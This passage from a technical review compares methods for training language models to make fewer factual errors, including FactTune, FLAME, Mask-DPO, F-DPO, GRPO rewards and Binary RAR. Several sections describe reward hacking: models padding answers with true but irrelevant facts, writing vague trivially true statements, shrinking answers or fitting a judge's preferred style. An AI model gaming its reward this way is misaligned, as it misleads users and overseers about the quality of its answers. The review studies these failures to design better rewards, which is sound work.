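In the preprint, Tian and colleagues also describe the tuned models as writing more direct sentences, with fewer casual phrases and less storytelling. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the fine-tuned model on 31 of 40 questions with Llama-1, and on 21 of 32 with Llama-2.

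Some biographies no longer followed the order of the person's life. The fine-tuned Llama-1 began its biography of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani with his birth, which it wrongly placed in Mumbai. The FactTune-FS version began with his company and fortune, but it correctly gave his birthplace as Aden.

Fluency depended on the scorer used in tuning. In the ICLR version, GPT-4 compared 100 answers from each preference-tuned model with answers from the fine-tuned model. It rated FactTune-EC more fluent 80% of the time and FactTune-MC 75% of the time, but FactTune-FS, which had the largest gains in accuracy, only 33% of the time.

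A sample biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig, generated by the FactTune-FS model, shows both the terser style and the errors that remain. It mentions the films *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice in five sentences. It also credits Gerwig with a best actress Oscar nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

### A later test on a newer model

Gu and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model that had already been trained for chat. They trained it on questions about a wide range of topics and tested it on biographies, among other things. Factual precision on biographies rose from 30.3% to 38.0%. Incorrect claims fell from 31.6 to 24.0 per answer, and correct ones fell slightly, from 16.8 to 15.9. On new questions of the kind used in training, the share of sentences without errors rose from 49.2% to 56.8%.

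These are error reductions of 11% and 15%, close to what Tian and colleagues got when they tuned Llama-2-Chat. Preference tuning seems to help chat models, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. Later methods may not do better. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used five of them to train the same Llama-3.1 model, with smaller training budgets than the original studies, and found that none substantially improved it.

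## Do better preference pairs help, and do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Most developers want a general assistant, not a model that only writes biographies, and the training that produces an assistant can itself add unsupported claims. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured this with Llama-2 70B. The pretrained model, given a few worked examples, wrote biographies with a factual precision of 53.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers lowered this to 44.7%, and DPO for helpfulness lowered it to 42.3%. Precision fell partly because the answers got longer. Fine-tuning added about six correct claims and thirteen incorrect ones to each biography.

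### Fine-tuning on what the model already knows

A smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B shows how good answers can make bad training data. Lin and colleagues had the model write biographies with retrieved passages in view, which raised precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model on these better biographies, either by fine-tuning or by making them the preferred answers in DPO:

| Training | Precision | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
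|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-backed biographies preferred to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last row shows by far the worst result, even though its preferred answers were the most accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar facts in the retrieved passages, the same problem Kang and colleagues found with trivia questions.

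The model may also have learned a difference in style during DPO. Gu and colleagues tried something similar with Llama-3.1-8B, showing the model a reference document only when it wrote the preferred answers. The tuned model seems to have learned to write as if it had a document to consult. It wrote more than twice as many sentences as before, and the share without errors fell from 49.2% to 39.4%.

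FLAME therefore uses the model's own knowledge whenever a prompt asks for facts:

1. A fine-tuned model sorts the instructions into those that need a factual answer, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig going to the moon.
2. For each fact-seeking instruction, the pretrained model writes ten answers, guided by five similar instructions with human answers. These ten replace the human answer in fine-tuning. Other instructions keep their human answers.
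3. For DPO, the newly fine-tuned model writes several answers to each instruction and rates them for helpfulness, which gives ordinary preference pairs.
4. For fact-seeking instructions only, a program also checks the answers' atomic claims against retrieved passages. It pairs the most accurate answer with the least accurate, unless the two differ too much in helpfulness.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, FLAME raised precision from 42.3% to 47.9% on biographies and from 52.9% to 58.9% on FAVA, a set of open-ended requests for information. The error rates fell by 10% and 13% respectively, and the number of correct claims rose slightly. An automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinary model 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't make the answers less helpful. FLAME's precision on biographies was still below the pretrained model's 53.1%, but its biographies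 contained 26 correct claims, compared with 15 for the pretrained model.

Sorting the instructions matters mainly for helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs for every instruction, precision on biographies rose by about two more points, but the win rate against the ordinary model fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### Labeling sentences instead of answers

FLAME still puts one label on a whole answer. Suppose a preferred answer about Elin Varga, the invented engineer, has two sentences, one true and one false, and the rejected answer has one true sentence and two false ones. Ordinary DPO treats every sentence in an answer alike. Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO and the sentence-level part of FactAlign, a method from Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, don't:

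| Answer | Sentence | True? | DPO | Mask-DPO | FactAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Elin Varga was born in Győr in 1931. | Yes | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Preferred | She designed the Lenz footbridge. | No | Raises | Ignores | Lowers |
| Rejected | The Lenz footbridge opened in 1974. | Yes | Lowers | Ignores | Raises |
| Rejected | Elin Varga designed it with Otto Brandt. | No | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers |
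| Rejected | She was born in Vienna. | No | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers |

The last three columns show whether the training signal pushes a sentence's probability up or down. Mask-DPO gets its column by dropping terms from the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β M⁺ − β M⁻ )

M⁺ is the sum of log [π / π_ref] over the true sentences in the preferred answer, and M⁻ is the same sum over the false sentences in the rejected answer. The other sentences are masked out of these sums but stay in the text as context for predicting the sentences that follow.

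Gu and colleagues used a model called ANAH-v2 to label the sentences in their training data. Mask-DPO raised the share of error-free sentences on new questions from 49.2% to 77.5%, while DPO with the same labeler but no mask reached 68.4%. However, ANAH-v2 also graded these answers. When FActScore graded answers to the same questions, precision rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. Errors therefore fell by 56% under ANAH-v2's grading but by 8% under FActScore's. The mask accounted for about a third of the gain on each measure.

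FactAlign builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which is easy to apply to single sentences because it needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each piece of text, not a preference pair. A sentence counts as good if the evidence supports all of its claims, and a whole answer does if its F1@100, which combines precision with detail, is above 0.75. Training uses both kinds of label, along with general preference data, and runs for three rounds, with the model writing new answers for each.

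Because F1@100 rewards detail, FactAlign can make answers longer without making them much more accurate. With Gemma-2B, a small Google model, F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, so unsupported claims rose from roughly 15 to 28. The improvement was more useful for Llama-3 8B, which already wrote long answers. Its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer.

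The sentence labels seem to protect precision. After one round of training with them, Gemma-2B had a precision of 78.4%. Without them, its precision was 73.3%, lower than before training.

### Correcting pairs that prefer the false answer

General preference data can also teach a model errors, because people may prefer a wrong answer. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an annotator who might prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra".

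Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it isn't. If the preferred answer has a 1 and the rejected answer has a 0, the program swaps them. It then trains on all the pairs with the loss

loss = −log σ( β (m − λ Δh) )

where m is log [π / π_ref] for the preferred answer minus the same for the rejected one, as in ordinary DPO. Δh is the rejected answer's label minus the preferred answer's. It is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if the two labels match, in which case the loss is the same as DPO's.

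λ sets how large a gap the model must open between a factual answer and a false one, and Chaduvula and colleagues recommend setting it to 100. If β is 0.1, a pair with Δh = 1 then starts with a loss of about 10 instead of 0.69 and pushes the model about twice as hard as an ordinary pair. That push stays close to full strength until the gap m nears 100. Without the margin, it would weaken as soon as the gap started to grow.

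With Qwen3-8B, F-DPO cut the hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084, while ordinary DPO cut it to 0.302. Most of the improvement came from the margin, since F-DPO without the swaps reached 0.150 and DPO with the swaps reached only 0.280. The hallucination rate is the share of whole answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, so it can't be compared with a claim error rate.

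GPT-4o-mini also supplied the labels for training, so the tuned model may have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8. But the scores sometimes measure something other than accuracy. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o-mini gave 1 out of 10 to answers that went along with harmful requests, partly because the answers were unethical, and much higher scores to answers that refused or redirected the request. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers that the judge labeled unhelpful also fell, from 49.2% to 12.4%, so some of the gain may reflect better answers in general.

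Chaduvula and colleagues created some of the false answers in the training data by having a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while still sounding confident. This gave them enough pairs in which only one answer was factual, and these made up 20,000 of the final 45,000. A rewritten answer can stay close to the original in style, so the pair can isolate the factual difference. But another model invented these errors on request, so they may not be the ones Qwen3-8B tends to make.

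The large gain was on held-out examples from the same dataset. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030, or from about 14 answers with hallucinations to 24. Other models improved on this test, but mostly by small amounts. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in picking the one true answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

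F-DPO does not change pairs in which both answers are factual, but such pairs can still teach the model a style. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found this problem while training models to recall newly learned documents. They used the reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected, but about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. DPO was mostly teaching the model to imitate the reference answers' length and wording, and to avoid its own correct answers.

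They reverse the pairs whose rejected answer is right and give them less weight. If two of six rejected answers are wrong and four are right, each reversed pair gets a weight of one half. The push towards the reference style is then 2 − 4 × ½ = 0, leaving only the factual difference. Strictly, this cancellation holds only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. The reversed version improved accuracy, while ordinary DPO on the same data didn't.

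### From biographies to other subjects

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two chat models on pairs of biographies and then tested them on other tasks. One test used questions with a false premise, such as asking why something happened that never did. Another used short questions about well-known people and things. These are the results for DPO, with precision for the first two tests and accuracy for the others:

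| Test | Llama-2 7B, before | DPO | DPO with atomic pairs | Llama-3 8B, before | DPO | DPO with atomic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 91.9 | 90.7 |
| FAVA | 60.4 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 82.9 | 56.0 | 67.3 |
| Short questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 77.3 |

Only a small part of the gain on biographies carried over to the other long answers, tested with FAVA. Llama-3's claim error rate fell by 41% on biographies and 10% on FAVA, and Llama-2's fell by 29% and 5%. The tests used only 44 biographies and 100 FAVA prompts, so the FAVA gains could be chance. Both models got worse at short questions, and Llama-2's drop grew when Yuan and colleagues trained it on more pairs.

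They explain the weak transfer as "under-alignment", meaning that training barely changed what the models wrote on new subjects. To test this, they compared the tuned Llama-2's word choices with those the original model would have made. The choices differed almost three times as often on biographies as on FAVA. That difference fits the small gains on FAVA, but under-alignment can't explain the false-premise results, because training clearly changed those, lowering Llama-3's score by 27 points and raising Llama-2's by 13.

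The proposed remedy is to add atomic pairs. A program splits the biographies into single facts and asks the model several times whether each one is true. If the model gives both right and wrong answers about a fact, those answers become a preference pair. These pairs restored accuracy on short questions, but for Llama-3 they also removed most of the gain on FAVA. Pairs made from ordinary trivia questions did equally well on short questions (77.9% for Llama-3), so the benefit there may come from training on short answers.

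Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, leave long answers out of training. They argue that precision scores mix accuracy with length, and that checkers often misjudge claims taken out of context. Short questions with known answers avoid both problems. They wrote roughly 181,000 such questions in Chinese across 21 subject areas, had the model answer each one several times, and paired its correct answers with its wrong ones. They report improvements on their own test and six others, including tests of helpfulness, while models trained on open-ended prompts got worse on some of these tests. Their test counts "I don't know" as wrong, so it can't show whether the model guesses more.

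Training on a wide range of subjects also helps when the answers are long. Gu and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, testing each model on topics that weren't in its training set. Training on 2,682 questions gave a score of 69.0% when each question was on a different topic, and 65.0% when there were three questions on each of 894 topics. With twice as many questions, the wider set gave 73.0% and the narrower set 71.6%.

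Huang and Chen trained Gemma-2B on 19 topics and tested it on those and 19 others. F1@100 was 7 points higher on the training topics and 4 points higher on the new ones than with training on general preference data alone. Since this score rewards detail, part of the gain on new topics may come from the model learning to write more.

### Does the model learn what it knows, or just to be cautious?

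On biographies, which weren't in its training data, Mask-DPO raised precision from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The model may have learned to tell which facts it knows, or it may have learned a cautious style and now write less about everything. Dropping claims at random wouldn't have changed precision, but stopping sooner would also have raised it, since early claims tend to be more accurate.

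Gu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that training changes more than style. First, they split the training topics by how close they were to the test topics in the model's internal representation. Training Llama-3.1 on the nearer topics gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the farther ones, while two random groups differed by only half a point. If the model had learned only a general habit of caution, the closeness of the topics shouldn't matter. With a second model, though, the gap between nearer and farther topics was only 2.4 points.

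Their second test is less convincing. They generated up to 256 answers to each question and kept the best. The model trained with Mask-DPO led the original by 23 points with one answer and by 13 with 256. They take the remaining gap as a sign that training changed the model's knowledge. But the score is the share of sentences without errors, so a model that writes fewer, safer sentences would also keep a lead.

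*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) includes a control that separates the two explanations better, although it uses supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. The researchers split a model's own answers into claims and removed those that a probe judged false. (A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.) They then fine-tuned the model on what was left. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of claims picked at random. These are the precision scores for Mistral-7B:

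| Training | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Random claims | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Claims the probe judged true | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

Training on randomly chosen claims produced about half of the gain on biographies, two thirds on plots and a fifth on medical terms. The rest came from using the filters to choose which claims to keep. The random version may overstate the effect of style, because it kept fewer claims where the filters had found few true ones. Its training data therefore still partly reflected which subjects the model could write about accurately.

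Some of this ability carried over to new subjects. Training Llama-2 on filtered biographies raised its precision on medical terms from 33.2% to 49.2%, with 28 claims per answer and no refusals. The copy trained on random medical claims reached only 41.2%, even though it made only 14 claims per answer. Transfer in other directions was less reliable. Training Llama-2 on medical terms barely changed its precision on plots, and Mistral-7B trained on plots declined to write 44.5% of biographies.

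Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that the model didn't only become more cautious. After DPO on biographies, Llama-3 made fewer incorrect claims on FAVA (10.8 instead of 12.0) and more correct ones (29.2 instead of 27.0). But it got worse at short questions, where it has to produce the right answer and can't improve by leaving out a doubtful claim. Long-answer pairs seem to be better at teaching a model to leave out doubtful claims than at helping it recall correct ones.

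## What does online reinforcement learning add, and what goes wrong?

Preference pairs go out of date during training. Suppose a model often credits Elin Varga, the invented engineer, with designing the Lenz footbridge. Training on pairs may correct that error, but the tuned model may then start falsely claiming that Varga won a prize. No pair penalizes the new error, because the original model wrote all the answers. In online reinforcement learning, the current model writes new answers throughout training, so its new errors are scored too.

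The main obstacle was how long it took to check answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on nearly 16,000 answers, four for each of about 3,900 prompts. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer, so checking them one after another would have taken three weeks. They cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running the searches and checks in parallel, using 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

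They also wanted to fix the low factual precision of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Across six sets of prompts for long answers, DeepSeek-R1 had a factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They suspect this is because developers had used reinforcement learning mostly to reward correct math and code.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

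Most of this work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for math problems. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a program gives each answer a reward r. An answer's advantage A measures how its reward compares with the others:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four biographies of Varga earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The advantages are then 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first biography more likely and the last one less likely. (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues skip the division, so their advantages would be 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2.)

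The training program then adjusts the model to maximize the average, over all the tokens in all the answers, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- **ρ** is the token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the copy that wrote the answer. It starts at 1.
- **clip** keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% earns nothing extra in that round of training. The same limit applies to lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer.
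- **KL(π ‖ π_ref)** measures how far the model π has drifted from a frozen reference model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

PPO, the older algorithm, needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a false sentence in a good biography becomes more likely along with the true ones, as in DPO. And if all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

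### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues published their method in August 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. Their reward has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims in the answer and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

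The first part is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. This avoids dividing by zero, but it also lowers the scores of very short answers. One supported claim out of one scores 1/2, or 0.5, while fifty out of fifty score 50/51, or 0.98. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73, which is higher than the score for a single supported claim. The effect fades quickly, since ten supported claims out of ten already score 0.91.

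The second part rewards detail, but only weakly. Doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.007 to the reward if λ is 0.01, and about 0.07 if λ is 0.1.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of its own sampled answers, then trained it further with either DPO or GRPO. The table gives averages over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. μ is 0.1 wherever relevance is included.

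| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
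| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was rewarded for precision and relevance. Its claim error rate was 31.9%, down from 55.0%, a relative reduction of 42%. The abstract describes a three-part reward, but this model's reward leaves out the detail term.

### How models hack the reward

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read its answers and found many general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

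An accurate, detailed answer that changes the subject would score well on precision, detail level and F1@K. Reporting detail alongside precision therefore shows when a model has learned to write less, but not when it has learned to stray from the question. Adding the relevance term to the reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. With a large weight on detail, the win rate fell below 50% again, even though the reward still included relevance.

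A model trained with DPO may also learn a shortcut. More accurate answers are often shorter because they leave out false statements, so the model may simply learn to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the preferred answer's length was within 10% of the rejected one's. They also required a gap of more than ten points in precision, so that each pair taught the model something about accuracy. DPO with these pairs didn't reduce the average level of detail, but GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers most of the time.

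DPO and GRPO reached almost the same precision (67.8% and 68.1%) and differed mainly in win rate (37.8% and 54.4%). Much of that difference seems to come from what each method rewarded. The DPO pairs were chosen without considering relevance. Without its relevance term, GRPO had a win rate of 43.5%, so that term accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Choosing relevant answers for the DPO pairs might also have closed much of the gap, but this wasn't tested.

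No people checked these results. The final evaluation used different models from those in the training reward, which makes it less likely that the trained model was exploiting one judge's quirks. But the reward and the evaluation both used VeriScore's procedure to measure precision, so a weakness in that procedure could affect both.

### All or nothing: Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues simplified the reward in October 2025. Their method, Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), gives an answer 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A biography with one wrong date therefore gets 0, the same as one with twenty errors.

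Before training, a Google search using an existing answer to each prompt collects up to ten web pages. During training, a search program picks the eight passages that best match the model's new answer, and Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with them in one pass. Because this method doesn't split the answer into claims, it runs two to four times as fast as scoring with VeriScore.

Padding a response with true but irrelevant facts doesn't raise its Binary RAR reward, because they can't make up for an error. If a biography of Varga has five supported claims and five unsupported ones, adding ten true facts about bridges in general raises its precision from 50% to 75%. Its Binary RAR reward is still 0 if any of the original claims contradicts the documents. A biography without contradictions already gets the maximum reward, so adding facts can't help and risks introducing a contradiction.

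The same logic favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with ten claims gets the reward 60% of the time, one with thirty gets it 21% of the time, and one with no claims always gets it. The KL penalty has to prevent this by penalizing the model for moving far from its original way of writing. In one test, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers with β at 0.001 but not at 0.003. But Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for their main Qwen3-8B model and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, so the safe value probably depends on the model.

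They also tried three rewards that fall between theirs and VeriScore:

- **A VeriScore with a pass mark.** An answer earned 1 if its VeriScore was above 0.5. The reward still depended on the style of the answer, and the answers got less useful.
- **The share of claims without contradictions.** The model learned to add true statements that were less relevant.
- **A rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker.** The model learned to write in styles that the checker preferred.

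The reward worked best when the model lost it for any error in the answer. A pass mark alone was not enough, and neither was checking only for contradictions.

### Claims that no document mentions

The checker is instructed to give a 1 as long as nothing in the answer contradicts the documents, even if some of the information isn't in them. In the biography of Varga, the true claim that she played the cello would pass because the encyclopedia doesn't mention music. An invented claim that she won a chess tournament would pass for the same reason. Binary RAR therefore penalizes unsupported claims only when the documents contradict them.

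Ignoring unsettled claims could leave out most unsupported claims, because annotators in the VeriScore study found far more unsettled claims than contradicted ones. It avoids penalizing a correct answer when the search fails, but a model could learn to invent details too obscure for any document to contradict.

Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, which did require evidence for each claim, suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

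### How Binary RAR compares with other training

The paper gives two starting claim error rates for Qwen3-8B on long answers. Its results table shows that 76.2% is the rate for biographies alone, while 61.9% is the average of that rate and the 47.6% rate on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about many kinds of people, places and things. The abstract's 39.3% reduction is the fall in that average to 37.5%.

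| Model and training | Error rate, biographies | Error rate, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 81.9% | 50.5% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| DPO | 73.4% | 43.9% | 39.6 | 58.1 |
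| VeriScore reward | 61.1% | 32.6% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 46.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

With the larger model, Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward were almost equal on WildHallucinations and six points apart on biographies. They differed more on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general instructions. The VeriScore reward lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by less than one point. According to Chen, Asai and colleagues, the VeriScore model had learned to write vaguer statements that were trivially true. Scores on math and coding barely changed with either reward.

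The comparison is probably unfair to VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as based on the share of supported claims and mention no term for relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that a similar reward, based only on precision, made answers less helpful. *Only Say What You Know*, which uses both methods as baselines, includes terms for detail and relevance in its VeriScore reward.

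Chen, Asai and colleagues also used the ten skill tests during training, stopping a run if its score on any of them fell by more than 10%. The results therefore probably make the methods look somewhat safer than tests that played no part in training would. They also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000.

The two studies got different results with DPO. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' study, it cut the average claim error rate by 41%, nearly as much as GRPO. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' study, it cut the rate by only 14% with Qwen3-8B, less than half as much as either online method. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to DPO's fixed answers, since even the preferred ones sometimes contain errors. But the preferred answers in the other study were also fixed and sometimes contained errors. The studies used different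 models, prompts and checkers, so it isn't clear how much more accurate online training makes a model than training on well-chosen pairs does.

### Does the detail survive?

A third study casts doubt on whether all-or-nothing rewards preserve detail. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer a reward of 1 only if a reference text supported every claim, and subtracted up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information. This is stricter than Binary RAR because a claim also fails if the reference doesn't mention it. They also removed the KL penalty. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer.

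These are their results for Qwen3-4B on long answers. The number of supported claims is the precision multiplied by the average number of claims:

| Test | Precision, before | After | Supported claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 28.7% | 75.7% | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| LongFact, general topics | 89.9% | 97.3% | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| FACTS Grounding, document supplied | 83.6% | 93.1% | 7.1 | 3.9 |

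On biographies, where most of the original claims were unsupported, the model improved on both measures, even though it declined to answer about 30% of the prompts. On LongFact, where it was already accurate, training removed about two unsupported claims and six supported ones per answer. The evidence that Binary RAR preserves detail therefore comes from biographies. Training may remove more detail in subjects where a model is already accurate.

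Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to stop the loss. In one, a judge compared the information in each answer with that in the original model's answer. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized the errors in the longer originals. In the other, the reward rose with the number of claims. The answers got longer, but on all three tests they were less accurate than those from any other version.

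Wang and colleagues also compared the all-or-nothing reward with a graded reward based on the share of supported claims. The graded reward led to marginally better claim-level precision. This contradicts Chen, Asai and colleagues' finding that an all-or-nothing reward reduces errors more, but Wang and colleagues didn't report whether the model trained with the graded reward gave equally helpful answers.

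*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same conflict when models work from a supplied text. Rewarding Qwen3-4B only for avoiding hallucinations cut the share of summaries with a hallucination from 7.3% to 0.7%, but also lowered its creative writing score from 17.0 to 9.7 and made its answers shorter. Rewarding it only for good writing raised the creative writing score to 43.4 and the hallucination rate to 24.3%.

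HARPO gives the reward for writing only if a checker finds no hallucination, so good style can't compensate for an invented detail. Training also starts with mostly creative tasks and gradually shifts to factual ones. The resulting model hallucinated in 1.1% of summaries and scored 27.5 for creative writing. The order of the tasks mattered a lot, since mixing them at a fixed ratio gave a hallucination rate of 4.1%. But the checker used in training also measured these rates, and it missed 39% of the summaries that people had labeled as containing hallucinations. The true rates are therefore probably higher.

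### Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

Any of these rewards can miss errors in the reasoning if it scores only the final answer, as Search-R1's does. If that answer is right, training also makes any false steps that led to it more likely.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that rewarding only correct answers also makes learning unstable. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 99 out of 100 attempts produce no update and the other produces a large one, so the updates' standard deviation is about ten times their average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't change it. These arguments explain why such training might fail to correct errors, but they don't prove that it adds new ones. In Li and Ng's tests, DeepSeek-R1 was less truthful than DeepSeek-V3, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than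 GPT-4o on all three hallucination benchmarks.

The FSPO method compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence such as Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for a correct answer. It also changes the advantage of individual sentences. A contradicted sentence gets −1 even if the answer has an advantage of 1, and a supported sentence gets 1 even if the answer has an advantage of −1, so the model can still learn from the true steps of a failed attempt.

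FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 48.0% to 83.0% on a test of choosing the correct answer from two options. It also did better than training with GRPO on the same questions with a reward only for correct answers. The test measures whether a model recognizes a false answer, not whether it avoids writing one.

Nie, Deng and colleagues studied small models answering questions about a supplied text in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026). On one test, 67% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were faithful to the text, but only 6% of its chains of thought were faithful in every sentence. When they trained the model with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers, its answers became more faithful but its reasoning became less faithful.

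FaithRL cuts off the reasoning at the first unfaithful sentence and has the model try again from that point. The two attempts share a beginning, so comparing their rewards helps show which step went wrong. FaithRL also rewards faithful sentences directly, but only if the final answer is correct. Averaged over five tests, 79.8% of the small model's answers were faithful with FaithRL, compared with 77.3% with GRPO and 69.5% with FSPO. Without the second attempts, FaithRL's figure was 67.2%.

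Models can hack these rewards too. When a model learned to write reasoning steps that were correct but added nothing, Nie and colleagues penalized sentences that repeated earlier ones in slightly different words. This is the same problem as the true but irrelevant facts about immigration law, except that it occurs in the reasoning instead of the answer.

Checking every sentence is also slow. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the checker with a method called CorVer, which extracts two names or things from each sentence and counts how often they appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if they never do, +0.1 if they do at least twenty times, and a smaller penalty or no reward in between. Training took under two hours on average, compared with ten for FSPO.

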